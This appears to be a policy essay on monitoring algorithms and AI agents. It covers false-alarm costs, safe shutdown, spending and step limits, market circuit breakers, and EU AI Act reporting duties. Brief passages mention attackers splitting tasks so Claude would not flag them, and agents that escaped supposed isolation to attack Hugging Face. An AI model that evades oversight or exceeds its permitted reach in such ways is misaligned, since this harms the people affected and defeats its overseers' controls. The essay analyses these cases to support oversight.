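| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Catching the last 1% of harmful tasks would hardly change these figures. Half of the detector's alarms would be correct only if false alarms were about as rare as failures.

A detector can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. If each harmful task costs $10,000, stopping 9.9 a day saves $99,000. With 10,000 false alarms a day, the detector saves money overall if each false alarm costs less than $9.90. Delaying a hotel booking by 15 seconds probably costs less than that, but cancelling it may cost far more.

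An automatic shutoff acts instantly, but if a person has to approve every restart, harmless tasks stopped by mistake wait in a queue. At two minutes each, 10,000 false alarms take 333 hours to review, or a day's work for about 42 people. A second automatic check that clears 99% of the false alarms would leave only 100 for people to review. That works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

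### When stopping does harm

A shutoff is safe only if the system can remain stopped without causing harm. Even the nuclear reactor that Chiodo and Müller use as a model needs cooling after it shuts down, because just after the control rods drop, its fuel still gives off about 6% or 7% of the heat produced at full power.

Sharp swerving is one suggested trigger for shutting off a self-driving car. But the car may be swerving to avoid a child, and a shutoff could cause the collision. Stopping suddenly in a motorway lane is also dangerous. The car needs a planned way to stop, such as slowing down gradually and pulling over, and enough working equipment to do it.

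Stopping halfway through a transaction can leave records or purchases incomplete. If a bank's computer stops after taking $30 from one account but before adding it to another, the money is missing from both. Databases deal with this by either completing both changes or undoing both after an interruption. An AI agent that has bought a non-refundable flight but not yet booked a hotel can't always undo that purchase, so its limits should apply before it pays for anything.

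In a power grid, an automatic shutoff can be dangerous because it moves the load to other lines. Suppose five lines can each carry 100 megawatts, and each is carrying 85. If one switches off, the other four have to share 425 megawatts, or about 106 each, which overloads them all. Their own shutoffs may then disconnect them too, causing a blackout even though every device worked as intended.

### Shutoffs that set off other shutoffs

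Crypto exchanges use a shutoff with a similar weakness. A trader might put up $1,000 of their own money to hold $10,000 worth of a coin. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's software sells the coins shortly before the price falls that far. The sale protects whoever financed the other $9,000, but it pushes the price down towards the level at which the software will sell the next trader's coins.

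On 10 October 2025, crypto prices plunged after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion worth of positions in about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. Some exchanges also used auto-deleveraging, a last resort that closes other traders' profitable positions when the exchange can't cover the losses in the usual way.

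Auto-deleveraging can remove protection that a trader has arranged against losses. Suppose someone owns $1 million of a coin and has an equally large bet on its price falling, so that gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet, the trader still owns the coin and will lose $100,000 if its price then falls 10%.

The tariff news would have lowered prices anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the forced sales. Crypto exchanges had no common halt that could have interrupted those sales. But adding a market-wide halt can create new interactions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares with individual price limits. On one measure, the tendency of share prices to move toward those limits was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt.

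### Limits for AI agents

A company can measure what an AI agent does without understanding its reasoning, such as how much it spends, how many messages it sends and how long it runs. Marín and Chaudhary cite agents in a laboratory that were stuck in a loop for nine days. An agent acting once a minute would take 12,960 steps in that time, but a limit of 100 steps without approval would stop it in under two hours.

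A spending limit can stop a series of small payments only if it applies to their total. Suppose an agent keeps repeating a $50 payment because it never receives a confirmation. A limit of $100 per payment will never stop it, but a limit of $500 a day will stop it after ten payments.

Other harms depend on the order of the agent's actions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a customer database and sending an email may each be harmless, but sending an email after reading the database may leak the data. A fixed ban on all external email would prevent this leak but also block much legitimate work. The checking program they propose would be more selective, but it has to estimate whether the next step is acceptable, so false alarms are again a problem.

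Chiodo and Müller argue that only one party to a harmful interaction needs an effective shutoff. This is true if that party is an essential link in the feedback loop, as each bookseller on Amazon was. Even then, stopping the loop may not repair the damage. If profnath's software had frozen its price at $18.65 million, bordeebook's would have stayed at $23.70 million until somebody corrected one of them. But when 50 agents overload a server by repeating rejected requests, one agent's shutoff removes only a fiftieth of the load. The server's operator can do more by limiting requests from all 50.

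Marín and Chaudhary write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already offer some of these controls, letting customers restrict an agent's permissions and tools. They say Amazon's system checks each action separately, with no memory of earlier ones. By their account, it can block a forbidden tool but can't detect that an agent's behaviour is drifting.

Their own design is meant to fill this gap by tracking behaviour over time, tightening limits as risk grows and using a kill switch as a last resort. They prove that the controller always has a permitted action available, but only because stopping is always permitted. The proof doesn't show that stopping is safe when an agent is halfway through a task. They also describe how such controls can go wrong. Strict limits block more actions, which the system records as further anomalies, and these seem to justify even stricter limits.

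Without tests of this design or the one by Kaptein and colleagues, nobody can yet say how often such shutoffs would stop harmless work. Stock exchanges can count every trading pause and study what happened afterwards, but no comparable public record seems to exist for AI agents.

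## If not everything can be watched, what should be?

Chiodo and Müller accept that nobody can keep track of every algorithm, and propose registers, licences and required monitoring as partial measures. Each measure removes some of the risk, though none is enough alone. They compare the approach to cutting corners off a square until it is nearly a circle.

A register lists which algorithms are in use, where, and who is responsible for them. Chiodo and Müller would add a description of how each one behaves, but include only systems above some threshold of scale, impact and risk. Small companies could then look up the large systems they might encounter without having to register their own. The entries needn't reveal trade secrets. Even knowing which cars are self-driving would help.

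Companies or people who develop or deploy algorithms would need a licence. They would have to pass a test on safe practice, and could lose the licence if their work caused harm, as bad drivers can. Chiodo and Müller see no strong reason to limit licences to high-risk fields, though they write that someone must decide where to set a threshold. They expect licences to reach people whose work is too small for regulators to notice, such as the two booksellers on Amazon. It might be simpler to license the makers of pricing software, because one price limit built into the software protects every customer. But the failure at Knight Capital, a regulated broker, showed that a licence doesn't guarantee competence.

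The third proposal would require deployers to monitor their own algorithms and fit them with automatic shutoffs. Such a rule should also specify what happens after an alarm. Stein and colleagues point out that incident reporting in healthcare works best when connected to standard corrective actions.

### Does covering 70% of systems deal with 91% of collisions?

Chiodo and Müller write that dealing with 70% of algorithmic systems would deal with 91% of collisions. If measures cover 70% of systems, the chance that both systems in a random pair are uncovered is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In the other 91% of pairs, at least one system is covered. In general, measures that cover a share c of all systems cover at least one system in 1 − (1 − c)² of pairs, but both in only c².

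| Systems covered | Pairs with at least one covered party | Pairs with both covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 70% | 91% | 49% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% |

Which column matters depends on the measure. A shutoff on one party is sometimes enough, as it would have been with the two booksellers. Predicting whether two self-driving cars will swerve into each other requires knowing both cars' rules. Chiodo and Müller apply the 19% figure to a register of government systems, which they suppose make up a tenth of the total. But a register mainly helps people foresee interactions, so the more relevant figure is the 1% of pairs in which it would describe both parties.

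Even where a safeguard on one party is enough to protect a pair, that safeguard has to work. If safeguards work 80% of the time, independently of one another, then covering 70% of systems protects about 81% of pairs, compared with 91% if safeguards always worked.

Chiodo and Müller also suggest that the number of uncontrolled systems could grow fiftyfold in five years, which would multiply the possible interactions by 2,500. Even if measures dealt with 91% of those interactions, the remaining 9% would be 225 times today's total. Keeping unprotected interactions at or below today's total would require covering 98% of systems. If each algorithm kept meeting about as many others as it does now, interactions would grow only fiftyfold, and covering 86% of systems would be enough.

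### When a few systems have most of the contacts

The 91% figure is right on average for any network if the covered systems are a random 70%, but real registers are not random. Suppose that 1,000 algorithms include 10 hubs, such as large platforms' ranking or pricing systems. Each hub interacts with 500 small algorithms, and the small ones have another 1,000 links among themselves, for a total of 6,000 links.

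If watching one party to a link is enough, a regulator would achieve more by watching the 10 hubs than by watching 700 small algorithms. The hubs are just 1% of the algorithms, but they are involved in 5,000 of the 6,000 links, or 83%. Watching 700 small algorithms and no hubs would cover about 74%. If both parties must be watched, watching only the hubs covers none of the links in this example, because no hub interacts with another hub.

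Harm can be spread even more unevenly than contacts. Suppose that 10 algorithms form 45 pairs, and one pair causes 90% of all the harm. If measures cover seven of the algorithms, there are three pairs in which neither algorithm is covered. If the dangerous pair is one of those three, the measures deal with 93% of the pairs but at most 10% of the harm. If the seven are chosen at random, the chance of this is one in 15. The chance is higher if the owners of dangerous algorithms have more reason than others to stay off the register.

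### Four ways to choose what to watch

| What to watch | What it catches | What it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest systems | Faults that affect many people at once, and most links in a network with hubs | Small algorithms that harm one another | Large companies and their customers |
| The places where algorithms meet | Everything that happens there, including the activity of unregistered algorithms | Private dealings and chains that cross several platforms | Platform operators, who may charge their users |
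| Random samples | Common problems, including ones nobody suspected | Rare disasters | Everyone who must keep records, and the authority that reads them |
| The most tightly connected activities | Fast failures that spread | Slow harm and unknown connections | Operators of grids, exchanges and similar services, and through them the public |

Size is easy to measure, and the law already uses it. Stein and colleagues give the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, whose rules for the biggest platforms start at 45 million active users in the EU. Large systems also deserve attention because many users depend on them. If companies all screen job applications with the same few AI systems, a bias in one could shut an applicant out of much of the job market. But a size threshold would have excluded both booksellers from monitoring.

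Every algorithm that takes part in an exchange or marketplace leaves a trace, and the operator already keeps most of the records. Combining records from several exchanges or marketplaces is much harder. The combined record of American share trading, for example, has had a long and expensive history.

Random samples are the best protection against looking only where one expects trouble. Suppose an inspector examines 1,000 randomly chosen interactions out of a marketplace's million each day. If 1% of interactions are harmful, the sample will contain about 10 harmful ones. If only 10 in a million are harmful, the inspector has about a 1% chance of seeing one on a given day.

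An inspector can see both sides of more interactions by sampling transactions than by sampling algorithms. Keeping full logs for a random 1% of algorithms captures both sides of only one interaction in 10,000. If the inspector instead asked every party to keep its records of the same random 1% of transactions, the same amount of data would cover both sides of one interaction in 100. For instance, the parties could keep records of transactions whose reference numbers end in 00, though they would first need to agree on shared reference numbers.

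How tight a connection is depends on how fast harm grows compared with how fast someone can respond. A weekly check would have caught the booksellers' daily spiral while it was still easy to fix, but electricity grids, payment systems and share trading have many connections where only an automatic check is fast enough. The weakness of this approach is that people often discover a tight connection only when something breaks, as Amazon's engineers did in 2025 when a database failure caused their servers' leases to expire.

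A regulator with little money would probably do best to start by monitoring the places where algorithms meet in tightly connected activities, such as exchanges, where records exist and delay is expensive. It could then take random samples elsewhere to check whether serious problems are going unnoticed.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is one of the few laws that mention interactions between AI systems. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to describe in the technical documentation how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. After release, the provider must monitor the system's performance and, "where relevant", analyse its interaction with other AI systems.

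A provider can describe only the interactions it knows about. Its documentation is meant for authorities, so the developer of the other system doesn't normally see it.

The EU has postponed the documentation duty. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for AI in listed areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

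The duties to monitor systems and report incidents kept their original start date of 2 August 2026. But they apply to high-risk systems, and the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duties will probably have little effect before December 2027. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, which leaves providers three months to use it. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

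Many known or feared collisions between algorithms would fall outside these duties. A rule that multiplies a price by 1.270589 isn't an AI system under the Act, and the list of high-risk areas doesn't include share trading or petrol prices. The Act leaves nearly all regulation of self-driving cars to separate vehicle laws.

Chiodo and Müller's scenario of car chargers that all switch on at 2 a.m. is a harder case. AI that helps run the electricity supply is high-risk if it is a safety component. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A charging program that looks for cheap electricity seems to fit the exclusion. No program malfunctions in the scenario, because each works as its designers intended.

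### Who reports an incident that two systems caused?

*Article 73*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first.

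The Act called for guidance on these reports by August 2025. The European Commission published a draft and took comments until 7 November of that year. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes a single event with a single system at fault. They want it to recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interactions between systems, and that many small events can add up to serious harm. Their example is a cyberattack in which the attackers divided the work they gave Anthropic's AI model Claude into harmless-looking tasks, none of which would clearly have been reportable on its own.

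The Act is somewhat broader than the draft they describe. It covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", so a provider could report that its system was one link in a chain of causes. National authorities must also report every serious incident to the Commission, which could notice that two providers had reported the same event. But the providers might both report nothing, because each could find that its own system worked as designed and conclude that the cause lay elsewhere.

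Fernández Ashman and colleagues also ask that users, researchers and whistleblowers be given a way to report incidents. This would especially help with interactions, because an outsider can sometimes see both sides, as Eisen did with the two book prices. Their example of German petrol stations is less persuasive, because better guidance on reporting wouldn't bring petrol pricing within the Act.

A provider must tell the authorities before changing its system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This duty is useful for investigating interactions, but the owner of the other system doesn't have it if that system isn't high-risk, and might update it the next day.

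### Registers and identifiers in current rules

The AI Act also creates an EU database of high-risk systems, much like the register that Chiodo and Müller propose. Entries name the provider and describe the system's purpose, but don't list the other systems it interacts with.

Since August 2026, the Act has required AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The rule doesn't apply when an AI system deals only with other software, so an agent that books a flight entirely through an airline's website doesn't have to identify itself as AI to the airline's pricing program.

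Since 2018, European financial law has required investment firms to include in each transaction report a code for any algorithm that made the investment decision or carried it out. A supervisor can therefore trace a trade to a program, which the American trail doesn't allow. But each firm chooses its own codes, so two firms that bought the same software will report it under different ones, and a supervisor can't tell from the codes how many firms depend on one supplier.

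For the open internet, the work is at an earlier stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, set up a group in 2025 to agree on how bots should sign their requests to websites, though signatures alone won't show how an agent will behave. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed standards for agent identity as missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

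### Reducing the need to watch

Designers can also make interactions rarer, slower or less harmful, so that there is less to monitor.

Separating algorithms into isolated groups reduces the number of connections between them. If 30,000 agents can all contact one another, they form about 450 million possible pairs. Dividing them into 30 isolated groups of 1,000 leaves about 15 million. However, agents can then no longer work with useful partners in other groups. The separation also has to be checked, because OpenAI believed its agents were isolated before they attacked Hugging Face.

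Slower cycles give people time to respond. Austria slowed petrol pricing in 2011 by limiting stations to one price increase a day, at noon, while letting them cut prices at any time. Such a rule slows a price spiral, but it wouldn't stop pricing programs from learning to keep prices high. It can also delay changes that customers want, such as a refund or a corrected price.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the number of tool combinations that could be harmful. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools that might be dangerous together, such as one that reads customer data and one that sends email. An agent with five tools has 10 pairs, which a person can review in an afternoon. But counting pairs can understate the risk, because an agent that can write and run its own code may need no other tool to do harm.

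Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that all algorithms fail together. Chan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may share its weaknesses. Suppose 10,000 agents run on one model that has a serious fault on 1% of days. On those days, all 10,000 fail. If they are divided equally among 10 models with independent faults, at least one model fails on nearly 10% of days, but the failure usually affects only 1,000 agents. The average number of agent failures is the same, but days when all 10,000 fail become extremely rare.

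Variety can also cause problems, because different designs can clash, as those of the two imagined self-driving cars did. Companies could follow aviation's example by agreeing on a few common rules for what algorithms do when they interact, and keep different suppliers for everything else.

### Objections to wider monitoring

Monitoring algorithms often means monitoring the people who use them. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting data from volunteers or removing identifying details before analysis. Random sampling limits how much a regulator learns about each person, but does little to reduce the number of people it learns about. If the regulator keeps 1% of transactions, someone whose agent makes 500 a year has a 99% chance of appearing in the data. Totals, such as the number of payments agents made each minute, would be enough for many purposes.

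Whoever holds the records also gains power. Amazon sells its own products alongside those of independent sellers, so requiring it to study those sellers' pricing software could give it commercially useful information. A government could use agents' logs to track its critics, and Stein and colleagues warn that criminals could learn from incident reports.

It would be safer to leave records with the parties and let an authority request them after an incident, although this makes it harder to notice problems early. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office power to inspect and fine companies, and the AI Act sets some limits on the Office. The Office may use information from its investigations only for the purposes of the Act, it must publish its decisions, and a court can cancel its fines. It still both investigates cases and makes the first ruling on them.

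Fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $50,000 bill is 5% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 million and 0.005% for one that takes in $1 billion. The Omnibus lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Chiodo and Müller's threshold would exempt them from the register, but it would leave interactions between two small deployers uncovered. Platform operators and software suppliers could fill much of that gap with built-in limits.

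A company could also evade a threshold by splitting one large system into several that each fall below the limit, or by running it from another country. AI agents can complicate a register even when nobody intends it because, as Chan and colleagues note, an agent may start further agents to help with a task. One entry might then stand for a thousand running copies. Regulators can reduce evasion by counting together all the systems that one owner controls, and by requiring platforms to refuse unidentified agents where the stakes are high. Voluntary reporting is weaker because the companies that take part may not be typical.

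The hardest objection to answer is that oversight can give false assurance. Customers may trust a registered system more than they should, and engineers who believe that a monitor will catch mistakes may take less care. A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that some ways of overseeing agents rely on properties of current models that future ones may lack.

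Regulators can estimate how much a monitor misses by secretly staging harmless incidents. If the monitor detects 70 out of 100, its detection rate is about 70%, give or take nine percentage points. If it also found 35 real incidents over the same period, there were probably around 50 in total, and it missed about 15. This estimate is too optimistic if the staged incidents are easier to detect than the real ones, which is likely when the real ones are of a kind nobody has thought of.
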